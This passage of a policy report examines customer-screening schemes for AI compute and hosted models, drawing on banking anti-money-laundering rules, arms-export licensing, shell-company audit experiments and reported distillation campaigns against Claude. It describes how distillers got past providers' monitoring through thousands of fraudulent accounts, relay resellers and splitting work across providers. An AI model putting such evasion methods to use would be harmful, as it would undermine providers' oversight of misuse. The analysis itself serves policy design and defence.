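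Constantin (2026) notes in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* that Microsoft's plan would exempt open-weight models from government testing before release, to spare smaller developers rules they could not meet. Smith presented checks by cloud providers as an additional protection for such models, but these checks would miss anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines. Microsoft has a commercial interest in the plan because it sells the cloud computing on which many customers run these models. It would therefore gain from their spread, although it would also pay for the screening.

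### The case for copying the banks

Banks show that companies can check the identities of a vast number of strangers. A large bank opens accounts remotely for people and companies, and grades them by risk so that its staff can concentrate on a minority. AI companies face the same problems of scale and of customers who lie. They could also reuse work that banks have done because, as Egan and Heim point out, a company with a bank account has already gathered the documents that prove its identity and ownership.

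Reporting is more valuable still, because a single seller sees only its own customers. In June 2026 Anthropic complained about Alibaba to Congress, and OpenAI complained about it to the government. If both companies had been sending reports to one office in the same format, analysts there could have compared the accounts, payment details and methods, and warned other providers. American banks have similar arrangements. FinCEN can ask thousands of institutions to search their records for a named suspect, and the law protects banks that tell one another about suspected money laundering.

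AI companies would need similar protection, because American competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other about customers. Egan and Heim suggest new guidance or legislation. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. The method would help only if the customer gave both companies the same details.

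Pooling also works only if somebody files a report, and a customer that splits its training among unconnected providers may never trigger one. When American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, people similarly began to divide their deposits. Congress made this practice, known as structuring, a crime. Egan and Heim therefore also suggest light identity checks on all cloud customers, with the full procedure reserved for the largest. The light checks would at least leave records for investigators to compare.

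### Where the comparison breaks down

A payment has an amount, a date, a sender and a recipient, and these mean the same thing at every bank, so reporting rules can refer to them and software can look for patterns across millions of accounts. AI use produces no such uniform records. One company's customer might ask for help with a network scanner in a single long prompt, while another company's customer splits the job into 300 harmless-looking requests. Whether either is suspicious depends on the text and on who is asking.

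Chip-hours come closest to a standard record, so the banking model suits large rentals of computing power better than everyday use of hosted models. But chip-hours reveal little about what a customer is using the computing power for. Many providers promise not to look inside customers' work, and some offer "confidential computing", which makes looking technically impossible. A bank can ask for an invoice to learn the reason for a payment, but a cloud provider that asks a customer to describe its project may be able to check the answer only by looking at the pattern of use.

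Someone would also have to read the reports. FinCEN has decades of experience and works with counterparts abroad, 166 of which belonged to the international Egmont Group when Egan and Heim wrote. Its 2024 budget request was for $229 million and included 350 staff. No agency has a comparable job for AI. Companies currently choose whom to tell, as Anthropic did with Congress, and nobody has to follow up. Without trained analysts and a legal duty to act, a reporting rule would only produce paperwork. The Commerce unit in Egan and Heim's plan would have to be set up before the rule or at the same time.

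### Privacy and dependence on American firms

The most serious objection is that compulsory identity checks would connect a customer's passport to the private material a model provider holds. Banks already have sensitive records of what their customers spend, but a model provider may hold their questions about an illness or a divorce, a company's unreleased source code, or a journalist's notes about a source. Many people can use these services under a name that nobody has checked. If providers had to verify identities, a leak or a government demand could expose both the material and the name of the person it came from.

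A reporting duty with a ban on tipping off would make this worse. The provider might send a customer's prompts to the government, and the customer would never find out or have a chance to correct a mistake. Americans have lived with this in banking, partly because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that the Constitution does not protect the records a bank keeps about its customers. They might not accept the same treatment for their conversations with an AI. A security researcher or a dissident with a good reason to ask alarming questions might stop asking them.

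Egan and Heim answer much of this objection by applying their scheme only to a few very large customers, which protects privacy better than promising to handle everyone's data carefully. Those customers would have to disclose their owners and directors, but the provider would track their use of computing power only through records it already has, such as chip-hours. Because the provider could not see what the customer was doing, it would rarely detect a false statement of purpose. Microsoft's plan requires more of providers, since signs of "serious misuse" are hard to find without looking at use, but it would also limit the checks, in its case to large amounts of computing power and high-risk capabilities.

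Foreign customers also have reason to object to giving an American cloud provider their owners' home addresses, which it might pass to the American government. Egan and Heim accept that if the United States acts alone, customers who value privacy may move to countries with looser rules. This would cost American firms business and leave the American government with less information. A shared international standard would reduce the problem, because the rules would be similar wherever customers went. But FATF took years to build one for banks, and it still publishes lists of countries that fall short. Chinese cloud providers would also have little reason to join a scheme whose main purpose was to keep computing power from Chinese companies.

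### How much criminal money does the system stop?

The banking standard may not work well even for banks. In *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), the policy researcher Ronald Pol estimated that authorities recover less than 0.1 per cent of the money criminals make, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times the amount recovered. He concluded that the system burdens banks, taxpayers and ordinary citizens more than criminals.

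Defenders of the system can question the inputs, because nobody knows how much money criminals make and estimates of compliance costs often come from industry surveys. One survey, by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, a data company that sells compliance services, put the worldwide cost at $274.1 billion in 2022. But Pol's conclusion can hold even if the inputs are far off. If criminals made only a quarter as much as Pol assumed, the recovered share would still be under 0.4 per cent.

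A better reply is that recovery is the wrong measure. A suspicious activity report may help to convict a trafficker whose money nobody ever finds. Checks also make laundering slower and more expensive, which may deter some crimes. TD Bank's launderers bribed staff with gift cards, which suggests that even a badly run system got in their way. These benefits are plausible but hard to measure, because nobody can count the crimes that did not happen. The drawbacks are easier to see. Banks file many defensive reports, and they drop customers they would rather not check, a practice known as de-risking.

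The part of Pol's argument about cost is much weaker for AI if the scheme stays small. Checking a few dozen customers who each spend tens of millions of dollars on computing would cost much less than checking everyone with a bank account. The cost would be much closer to banking's if the government extended the checks to every paying user of a chatbot.

Reporting misuse after the fact can be less effective for AI sellers than for banks. Investigators can follow criminal money after it has left the bank and sometimes seize it, but if a customer uses rented chips to train a model and downloads the weights, a report filed the next month cannot bring them back. AI sellers can still do what banks do well, which is to notice patterns over time and report them, to counter repeated misuse such as distillation. For a single training run or a stolen capability, the check has to succeed before the customer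 gets access.

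## The arms-trade standard: permission first, checks after delivery

Arms exporters have long worked under the same constraint, because nobody can take back a missile once a militia has it. They generally need a government's permission for each sale. Chip exporters need it for only some sales, and companies that sell access to hosted AI models rarely need it.

### A sale through a broker

A broker arranges arms deals for others and may never own or touch the weapons. American arms law once dealt mainly with exports from the United States, so a dealer in Miami could arrange for Bulgarian rifles to reach an African army without American approval. The Export Compliance Training Institute quotes a House committee's warning that some such deals could fuel regional instability or support terrorism. Congress brought brokers under the law in 1996, and the next year the State Department added Part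 129 to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American rules on military goods.

Today the Miami dealer would have to register with the State Department and pay a fee, according to Lexaris' *22 CFR Part 129*. Registration doesn't authorise any particular deal. Because the rifles are foreign, the dealer would also need the department's approval to broker them, under eCFR's *§ 129.4 Requirement for approval*. The application names the other parties, the goods and the end user.

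The buyer, such as an East African defence ministry, signs an end-user certificate stating who will use the rifles and for what, and usually promising not to pass them on without the exporting government's consent. For more sensitive American weapons, the equivalent is a "nontransfer and use certificate", which the State Department can also ask the buyer's government to sign. A ministry's signature commits a state, which could lose future arms supplies if it breaks its promise, whereas the certification that BIS recommended for chips in 2025 comes from the customer and usually commits only a company.

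Bulgaria's licensing office then decides whether the rifles may leave. It might ask why an army of 4,000 wants 5,000 rifles, whether earlier shipments went missing and how the army treats civilians. Two governments can therefore stop the sale, and both learn who is supposed to end up with the weapons. By contrast, someone reselling access to an American AI model through a relay can usually start without any government's approval and need not tell anyone who the users are.

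When a deal needs a State Department licence, officials may check it at three points under a programme called Blue Lantern. Before granting the licence, they can have embassy staff ask the ministry named as the buyer whether it placed the order. That can expose a forged certificate, because the answer doesn't come through the dealer. They can check again between the licence and the shipment. After delivery, they can visit the armoury and compare its contents with the paperwork.

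### The tests in the Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, sets common rules for how governments make these decisions. More than 110 states have joined. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and announced in 2019 that it did not intend to, so the treaty's tests do not bind American officials. The treaty binds states, which then impose their own rules on companies.

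Article 6 bans outright any transfer that would breach a UN arms embargo or another treaty the state has joined. It also bans a transfer if the state knows, when authorising it, that the weapons would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. This last ban will rarely apply, because buyers seldom reveal such plans and a government can usually say it was unsure.

Article 7 requires the exporting state to assess any sale that Article 6 allows. The state must consider whether the weapons would contribute to peace and security or undermine them, and whether someone could use them to commit or facilitate serious violations of humanitarian or human-rights law, terrorism or organised crime. It must also take account of violence against women and children, and consider ways to reduce the risks, such as a joint programme with the buyer. If an "overriding risk" of any of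 these harms remains, it must refuse the licence.

The treaty doesn't define "overriding". Switzerland and Liechtenstein declared that they would refuse a sale if harm was more likely than not, while New Zealand read the phrase as "substantial risk". Others think a state may weigh the danger against the benefits to security. If officials saw a 30 per cent chance that police would use armoured vehicles to attack protesters, the Swiss reading would allow the sale, but New Zealand might well refuse it. A state that weighed the harm against better border security could approve the sale even if it put the chance at 70 per cent.

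Two further articles deal with hidden parties. Article 10 requires states to regulate brokers, but says only that their measures "may include" registration or written authorisation. Article 11 requires exporting states to assess the risk of diversion, and they can examine the parties to the deal, ask for more documents or refuse the licence. A state that discovers a diversion must respond, for example by warning other countries or investigating.

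Export controls on chips depend mainly on who will receive a product and whether the intended use is forbidden. Article 7 also requires officials to consider how a known and lawful buyer behaves, so an army can fail the assessment even if it passes every identity check.

### What inspectors find

In fiscal year 2025, the State Department began more than 390 Blue Lantern checks in 82 countries and closed more than 350 cases, according to a summary of its annual report by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It judged 27 per cent of the closed cases, about 95, unfavourable, down from more than a third of 341 cases the previous year.

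A check can come back unfavourable even if no weapons have gone astray. In 55 cases the foreign party refused to cooperate. In 29 the department had damaging information about the party or considered it unreliable, and in 20 it could not confirm the order or the delivery. In nine it could not confirm that the foreign party existed, up from one the year before, and five involved insecure storage. These add up to 118, so some of the 95 or so cases must have failed for more than one reason.

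The 27 per cent also doesn't measure how often buyers cheat. Officials pick cases partly by comparing applications with a watch list of about 295,000 names, so they should find more trouble than a random sample would. The 390 checks would also cover only about 2 per cent of the roughly 20,000 licence applications the department handles each year. The regional figures are even less reliable because they rest on so few cases. Half the closed cases in South and Central Asia were unfavourable, but the region accounted for only about 16 of the checks begun that year.

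When the US government itself supplies weapons to its partners, the weakness is instead in how it follows up possible violations. *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 possible violations by foreign partners as of February 2025. The State Department, which has to investigate them, had reported three violations to Congress since 2019. It could not show that it had decided whether most of the known incidents met the legal test for reporting, and it had not shared its findings with the Pentagon officials who could have acted on them.

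End-user certificates have failed with more damaging results when buyers passed the weapons on. In 2017 Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons found in war zones, published *Weapons of the Islamic State*, a three-year study of more than 40,000 weapons and pieces of ammunition recovered from the group in Iraq and Syria. Islamic State had captured much of its arsenal from the Iraqi and Syrian armies, which no certificate could have prevented. But it had also obtained some weapons that Eastern European members of the EU had sold to the United States and Saudi Arabia. The buyers had promised not to pass these weapons on without the sellers' consent, then supplied them to Syrian opposition forces. One anti-tank missile reached Islamic State fighters in Iraq within two months of leaving an EU factory, after passing through the United States and the Syrian war.

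The sellers in these cases knew who their buyers were, so better identity checks would not have helped. The buyers were friendly governments with a policy reason to break a promise. The sellers would have had to ask why the buyers wanted such weapons, since neither country's own forces had much use for Soviet-style ammunition.

### Looking at harm as well as identity

The European Union asks some sellers to consider for themselves whether their products could be used to cause harm. Article 5 of its 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, covers cyber-surveillance products that are not on the EU's control list. These products are specially designed to watch people covertly by collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunications systems. An exporter needs a licence if its government warns it that the product may be intended for internal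 repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. The exporter must also tell the government if its own due diligence reveals such a purpose, and the government then decides whether to require a licence.

In October 2024 the European Commission issued guidelines on how to do this. An exporter is "aware" of a purpose only if it has positive knowledge of it, so a mere possibility of misuse isn't enough. But the exporter can't satisfy the rule by staying passive. The guidelines advise it to consider whether the product could be used for covert surveillance, how someone might misuse it, who the buyers, end users and resellers are, and how to reduce any harm. A French company selling phone-tracking software to a foreign interior ministry would know who its customer is, but it would still need to find out whether the ministry tracks criminals or journalists.

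Article 5 probably doesn't cover most sales of AI models. A security agency could use a general-purpose model to summarise thousands of intercepted calls, but nobody designed the model specially for covert surveillance. The same would be true of ordinary cloud storage, such as the Microsoft service where the Israeli military kept its archive of Palestinians' calls.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, apply to every kind of product but aren't binding law. They ask companies to avoid causing or contributing to abuses, and to try to prevent abuses directly linked to their products through a customer. Companies are supposed to keep checking, because a customer's conduct can change.

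What a company should do about a customer's abuse depends partly on its leverage, meaning its ability to change the customer's behavior. A company with leverage should use it, and one without it should try to gain it, perhaps by acting with other sellers. If that fails, the company should consider ending the relationship, taking into account any harm that leaving might do to people's rights. A company that stays because it can't easily replace the customer should be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm, and should accept the consequences of staying.

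A cloud provider can have more leverage than an arms manufacturer because it can withdraw one service and leave the others running, as Microsoft did with a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. A model provider has far less leverage once it has installed its model on a classified network where it can neither monitor the model nor switch it off. Such a provider has most of its leverage before it signs the contract, so it should settle the limits on use and any inspection rights then.

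### Pre-approved data centres

One American scheme for AI comes close to arms licensing. In October 2024, a BIS rule in the Federal Register, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, let overseas data centres apply for advance approval to receive advanced chips. Suppliers could then ship to an approved operator without applying for a licence each time. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers*, the scheme built on an older one that had covered the Chinese factories of Samsung and SK Hynix. The new version excluded data centres in D:5 countries.

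An applicant had to disclose its current and potential customers, unless the law or exceptional circumstances prevented this. It also described its dealings with anyone on the main US restricted-party lists, its security arrangements and how much computing power each end use required. The Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments reviewed the application, and the host country's government had to give assurances that the technology would be used safely and securely.

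Approval came as a letter listing the permitted goods and any conditions. The operator might have to keep out people working for companies on the Entity List, limit the computing power it sold to customers of concern and admit American inspectors. Every six months it had to report its stock of chips, who its customers were and how they were using the computing power. The government would therefore learn who used the chips as well as who owned them, much as it learns from a broker's application who will finally hold the rifles.

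In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule split the scheme into "universal" and "national" approvals, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's conditions barred an American company with universal approval from placing more than half its AI computing power outside the United States. They also restricted where approved operators could train the most advanced models, and for whom. The guidelines reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, which were still in the regulations in August 2026, added a requirement closer to Article 7, that an operator have a credible plan for respecting human rights or a record of having done so.

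The scheme's present status is unclear. The training limits depended on the control on model weights, which BIS withdrew in November 2026 with most of the Diffusion Rule. The original scheme came from an earlier rule, so withdrawing the Diffusion Rule doesn't necessarily end it. But the November rule also amends Part 748, where the scheme sits, and BIS's summary of the changes doesn't mention advance approval. Morrison Foerster describes a lack of clarity since May 2025 about which parts of the Diffusion Rule were still valid. If the scheme survives, it is more useful now, because operators in Singapore and Malaysia without an American parent have come to need licences for advanced chips.

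### What a government knows that a seller doesn't

A seller could check a Dubai trading company's registry entry, website and director and find nothing wrong. But a licensing office might have an intercepted message showing that the director works for a foreign army, or a refused application that the director made under another company's name. In fiscal year 2025, the State Department reviewed 173,514 matches against its watch list and added 3,750 entries. No private company could assemble a comparable list, partly because much of the information is secret.

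A single office also receives applications from many sellers, so it could add up the orders of a customer that splits its computing among unrelated cloud providers.

Governments can also put pressure on other governments. A chip seller that suspects officials in a transit country of ignoring smuggling can do little except stop selling there. BIS says it will consider import restrictions, tougher licensing and a lower standing in the US export-control system for countries that tolerate evasion of its November rule. The host-country assurances for data centres rely on the same kind of pressure.

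Licensing also helps exporters who complain that they must guess how much inquiry will satisfy officials. An exporter that discloses everything it knows, gets a licence and follows the conditions has much less to fear if the customer later turns out to have lied. But a licence can take weeks, while a customer can open an account with a model provider in minutes, and no office could examine every new account. Licensing suits sales that are few, large and hard to reverse, such as thousands of chips for one data centre.

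### Promises, software and friendly governments

An end-user certificate depends mainly on the buyer's fear of losing future sales. That fear is reasonable only if someone records broken promises and checks the record before the next sale. GAO found that the State Department had no readily available information on how well foreign partners complied with their agreements, even though that information could inform decisions about future sales. A partner that broke an agreement could therefore expect to keep buying. The certificate still has some use as proof of what the buyer promised, which a government needs if it decides to act.

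Inspection after delivery works for rifles because an inspector can count them. In a data centre, an inspector can count the chips and confirm that they are running, but can't see whether they are training a weather model or a model for a foreign army. A downloaded model is harder to check, since finding one copy where it should be doesn't rule out others elsewhere. The provider of a hosted model can monitor its use over time, whereas Blue Lantern inspectors may see a weapon only once.

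An export licence can reveal very little about how a customer uses software. Israel's defence ministry licensed NSO Group to export its program Pegasus, which takes over a target's phone, to foreign governments. Some of them used it against journalists and opposition politicians, and the public learned this largely from outside researchers who examined the victims' phones.

Governments also judge their allies leniently. In June 2019 the Court of Appeal in London held that the British government had acted unlawfully in licensing arms for Saudi Arabia because it had not assessed whether the Saudi-led coalition had already broken humanitarian law in Yemen. The court left that assessment to the government, which concluded that any violations were isolated incidents and resumed licensing in July 2020.

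Policy towards rivals can also change. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for sales of certain chips to buyers in China and Macau with case-by-case review. A company that had refused such customers because Washington thought them too dangerous would have had to reconsider, even if it had learned nothing new about them.

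Export licensing is even less of a check when the opaque customer is the seller's own government. An American AI company needs no export licence to supply the Pentagon at home, and the Arms Trade Treaty doesn't cover a state that moves its own weapons abroad for its own use. Any limits must come from domestic law or from the company's contract, which the customer may refuse to sign.

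## Whether checks can see through a customer that hides

Banks, chip exporters and arms licensing offices all start by identifying the customer. Their rules are based on the expectation that requesting enough documents and comparing them with independent records will usually reveal the person behind a company. OpenAI relies more on monitoring what customers do. It accepted the Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese groups on the assumption that a customer can disguise its name more easily than its behaviour.

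Political scientists have tested the assumption about identity by posing as suspicious customers. The best evidence on behaviour comes from AI companies' efforts to find rivals who were using false accounts.

### Buying a company without showing a passport

Corporate service providers form many shell companies for clients, and may also supply an address or a stand-in director. FATF's standards require authorities to be able to find a company's real owner. In the early 2010s hardly any government registry recorded real owners, so in practice this depended on whether the provider had asked its customer for an identity document.

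In 2010 and 2011 Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, tested whether providers that set up companies ask customers for proof of identity. They invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails in their names to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted a company in order to limit liability, pay less tax and keep business confidential, and asked what identity documents the provider needed. The providers did not know they were being studied. After they replied, the consultant thanked them and did not go ahead.

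The researchers wanted to see a request for a notarised or certified copy of a government photo ID. In 48 per cent of replies the provider did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent it asked for none at all. Across the international sample, 8.4 per cent of all emails, including those that nobody answered, led to an offer of an untraceable company. A customer would therefore have had to write to about 12 providers, on average, to get one. A determined buyer can write to more. If each email has the same independent chance of success, the chance of at least one offer from 30 emails is

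1 − 0.916<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.93

Providers in tax havens were much stricter than those in rich countries. A customer had to approach about 25 providers in a tax haven to get an untraceable company, compared with about eight in a rich country. Providers in several countries that regulate them had near-perfect records of checking identity, so identity checks can work where regulators enforce them.

The researchers also varied how risky the customer looked. Some emails came from a consultant in a small, rich country with little corruption, such as Norway. Others came from someone who worked in government procurement in a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan. A third version came from a citizen of a country that people associate with terrorism, such as Yemen, who lived in Saudi Arabia and worked for Muslim charities. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so differences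 too large to be chance must come from the profile.

| Customer's profile (international sample) | Emails sent | No reply | Offer with no ID, share of all emails | Certified ID required, share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1,118 | 45% | 8.7% | 34% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 54% | 8.9% | 33% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 58% | 5.4% | 37% |

The last column shows that providers barely adjusted their checks to the risk. Some ignored the riskier customers, which protected them, but those that replied asked for certified papers about as often as they asked the Norwegian. One answered the terrorism profile by offering to form the company anonymously "for an extra $25".

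When the researchers sent a harmless question to providers that had never replied, more than 90 per cent ignored that too, so their silence was mostly not a form of screening.

Reminding providers of the international rule made no significant difference. Offering them extra money for confidentiality reduced the share that asked for certified ID. In the United States, mentioning the Internal Revenue Service, the tax authority, cut offers that required no ID from 11.1 to 7.6 per cent of emails.

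The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that offers without ID had risen slightly, from 8.7 to 10 per cent of emails, and demands for certified ID had fallen from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent. The team calls the comparison tentative because refusals had also risen and the list of providers was different. Still, the results make it hard to argue that a decade of stricter rules had improved matters. *Banking bad?* (2024), which grew out of a related experiment, also found that banks showed little sensitivity to risk.

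Registries of company owners spread during that decade, but many did not verify the information they received. The British company registry accepted an entry for a "Mr Jesus Christ", resident in "Heaven". A seller that checks a customer's answers against such a registry may only be comparing two statements by the same person.

The experiment tested firms that form companies, and AI companies may well be more careful, but they depend on those firms' work. A company that someone bought without showing a passport has a genuine registration number and registry entry, so it would pass a check on its name, address and number. To find its owner, the AI company itself would have to ask for the owner's identity. Even then the customer could name a stand-in, and the experiment cannot show how often that would work, because the invented consultants never had to produce a document.

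### False accounts by the thousand

Monitoring behaviour is most likely to catch distillation, because distillation takes so many requests. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

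Many of the prompts looked harmless on their own, such as a request to act as an expert data analyst. Anthropic noticed them because coordinated accounts sent variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times. It then worked out who was behind the accounts, and traced some of DeepSeek's to individual researchers. Monitoring therefore identified people the sign-up process had missed.

Anthropic has said little about how long detection took. It caught MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training, but did not say how many of the 13 million exchanges had happened by then. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

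Anthropic's later complaint about Alibaba allows a better estimate. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that the campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June 2026 and that Anthropic's letter to two senators carried the date 10 June. Anthropic must therefore have discovered the campaign within 49 days of its start. Over the 45 days that it lasted, almost 25,000 accounts produced more than 28.8 million exchanges:

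28,800,000 ÷ 45 = 640,000 exchanges a day

640,000 ÷ 25,000 ≈ 26 exchanges per account per day

A programmer could easily send Claude 26 messages in a workday. The accounts will have varied around that average, but many of them would probably have looked ordinary to anyone who checked them one at a time.

Closing the accounts does not recover the answers, and public exposure has not ended distillation. Anthropic publicly named Moonshot in February, but in July the president's science adviser accused Moonshot of having distilled Fable, a model Anthropic had released only the month before (Nusca, 2026). In a February memo to a House committee, OpenAI suggested that its own attempts to block distillation had not eliminated the problem (Taipei Times, 2026).

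### The September advisory

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on distillation. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as calling this "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. If the agencies are right about the dates, DeepSeek's campaign had been going for more than a year when Anthropic and OpenAI made their disclosures in February 2026, though the two companies may have known about it for some of that time.

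The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that they presented this as an inference, without direct evidence that the state had directed the campaigns. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. China's Ministry of Commerce had already rejected the charge against Moonshot and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

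Anthropic has an interest in making the accusations, because it competes with these companies and wants tighter controls on chips for China. In February it described its evidence but did not publish it. However, it said that industry partners had seen the same actors on their platforms, and OpenAI separately reported that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had tried to get around its restrictions. The broad claim that Chinese developers have distilled American models on a large scale is therefore well supported, although outsiders cannot check the figures for each company.

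They also cannot tell how many honest customers the detection systems wrongly flag. Suppose a provider has ten million accounts, of which 25,000 are false, and its system flags 90 per cent of the false accounts and 1 per cent of the honest ones. It flags 22,500 false accounts and 99,750 honest ones, so more than four in five flagged accounts are honest. Real systems may do much better because they can look at groups of accounts, but a provider that acts on a flag alone will punish many innocent people unless its system flags only a tiny share of honest accounts.

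The agencies made this problem more serious by suggesting that providers quietly give suspected distillers worse answers, since telling them would help them work around the measure. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that an honest customer caught by mistake would also get worse answers and have no way of knowing. That customer would therefore be less able to complain than one whose account was closed.

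### Resellers in the middle

Many of these requests reached the models through resellers. The agencies described a grey market of relays, called "transfer stations", that sell access to American models at a fraction of the official price and make it hard to trace who is asking. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones from other customers.

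A relay that mixes its users' requests in one account weakens monitoring as well as identity checks, because a student doing homework and a competitor collecting training data may share that account. Closing the account also cuts off the student, and Anthropic says a new account replaces each one it bans. The relay's operator is best placed to know the users but has little reason to ask about them, since many customers come to avoid such questions.

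Even an honest reseller can hide its customers. The Next Web reports that the distillers also sent requests through cloud platforms and third-party aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one service, and that some of these routes removed identifying information. A provider can try to fix this by contract, requiring authorised resellers to identify their large customers, keep records and pass on reports of abuse, but it has no contract with a relay that runs on false accounts.

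Because a campaign can use several providers' models at once, the agencies want model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators to share what they find. Anthropic already passes technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. In its June letter, it asked the government to clarify how much information competition law allows rivals to share, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. SecureWorld notes that the advisory did not say who would organise the sharing or what legal protection the participants would have.

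### Customers that a provider cannot watch

Some customers, such as hospitals and law firms, have legitimate reasons to keep a provider from seeing their work, and may buy a service with zero data retention. The provider can still scan each request as it passes through, so it may catch an openly dangerous one. But it can't compare this week's prompts with last month's to recognise a series of harmless-looking requests that together serve a dangerous purpose. If investigators later suspect the customer, they will have no text to read.

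With a private installation, even the scan happens only if the customer agrees to run it, so the provider may be relying on the very party it needs to watch. In a survey of 20 ways to oversee AI models in use, Ansari found that companies already sell or use the basic technology for 15. The methods work against users of low to medium ability when whoever runs the model cooperates, but none was adequate when a capable state ran the model itself. These ratings rest mainly on one researcher's judgement, though a second person rated seven of the methods and gave five of them the same rating.

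Encryption can also prevent a cloud provider from seeing a customer's data. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on the network, but the computer has to decrypt the data to work on it. Confidential computing keeps the data readable only inside a protected part of the chip, so the provider's staff cannot see it. Banks and hospitals want this as protection against dishonest employees at the cloud company, but it also hides a front company's data. The provider still has its billing and usage records.

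### What usage records reveal

A cloud provider can use such records to tell AI training from running a website, because training keeps many chips busy for days or weeks while they constantly exchange data. Classifiers that recognise training measure power draw, network traffic, and how hard the chips' cores and memory are working.

Power use alone is a cruder guide. Ansari cites BLOOM, an openly available language model that used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, or a steady 150 kilowatts. A climate simulation could draw the same power for as long. No published study measures how often someone relying on power readings would mistake other heavy computing for AI training.

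Even an accurate classifier identifies only the type of work. A provider can use it to find out that a customer who claims to run a website is training a model, which is a good reason to ask questions, but not to find out what the model is for. Accuracy also falls when a customer spreads training over several providers.

Chips could in theory record their own operations wherever they are. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters that do this, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that purpose-built meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough to be useful.

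Providers of hosted models can similarly use records to compare how much customers use with what they pay for, and to look for accounts that behave as a group. This is less intrusive than reading prompts, and it works even for customers whose text the provider does not keep.

### What each check catches

Identity checks and monitoring work better together than either does alone, because identity checks make it harder to open many accounts. If each ID could open only one account every 90 days, a limit like the one in OpenAI's 2025 check on organisations, Alibaba's alleged campaign would have needed about 25,000 people's documents. With only 100 accounts, each would have had to send 6,400 messages a day, which monitoring would easily have detected. Relays reduce this effect because they can borrow or buy accounts that real people opened, but they would have to pay for them.

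The combination is much less effective against a patient customer that needs only one account. A genuine company with a stand-in owner, a plausible business and moderate use could pass every check below. The seller would probably learn the truth only from an outside source such as a government, bank or journalist.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity documents and registry search | Invented people and companies; one person opening many accounts | Genuine companies that act for someone else; accounts that real people lend or sell |
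| Tracing owners | Subsidiaries whose parents appear in reliable records | Stand-in owners and parents that nobody has recorded |
| Monitoring prompts and answers | Large or repeated misuse, even by customers with good papers | Rare misuse, ordinary work for a forbidden owner, and anything the provider cannot read |
| Usage records | Big training runs, use that does not fit the customer's account of itself, and accounts that act together | The purpose of the work, and jobs that a customer splits among providers |

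## Which warning signs should end a sale

Checks on a customer usually turn up something odd rather than proof, such as a virtual office or a bill paid by a stranger, and the seller has to decide whether to sell, ask a question or refuse. The export-control, banking and arms-trade standards deal with different goods, but their warning signs fall into three groups. Some bar a sale whatever the customer says, some suspend it until the customer explains, and the weakest only justify a closer look.

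### Signs that bar a sale

The clearest sign is that the customer is on an official list, though the lists differ in what they forbid. American companies may have almost no dealings with anyone on the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, so a model provider must turn such a customer away. The Entity List restricts only exports, which do not ordinarily include access to a hosted model. A chip seller that refuses a company on the Entity List is therefore obeying the law, while a model provider that does so is usually applying its own policy.

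In November 2026 the US government added Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, to the Entity List along with Megaspeed, the Singapore firm that investigators suspect of diverting NVIDIA chips. According to Stanciuc's *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (2026), Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips and will fight the listing. Exporters must still treat Apex as a listed party in the meantime. Liang's *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (2026) gives Apex's registered address as a building that Alibaba and its shopping subsidiary Lazada lease. A seller that looked up the address before the listing could have guessed that Alibaba was the parent.

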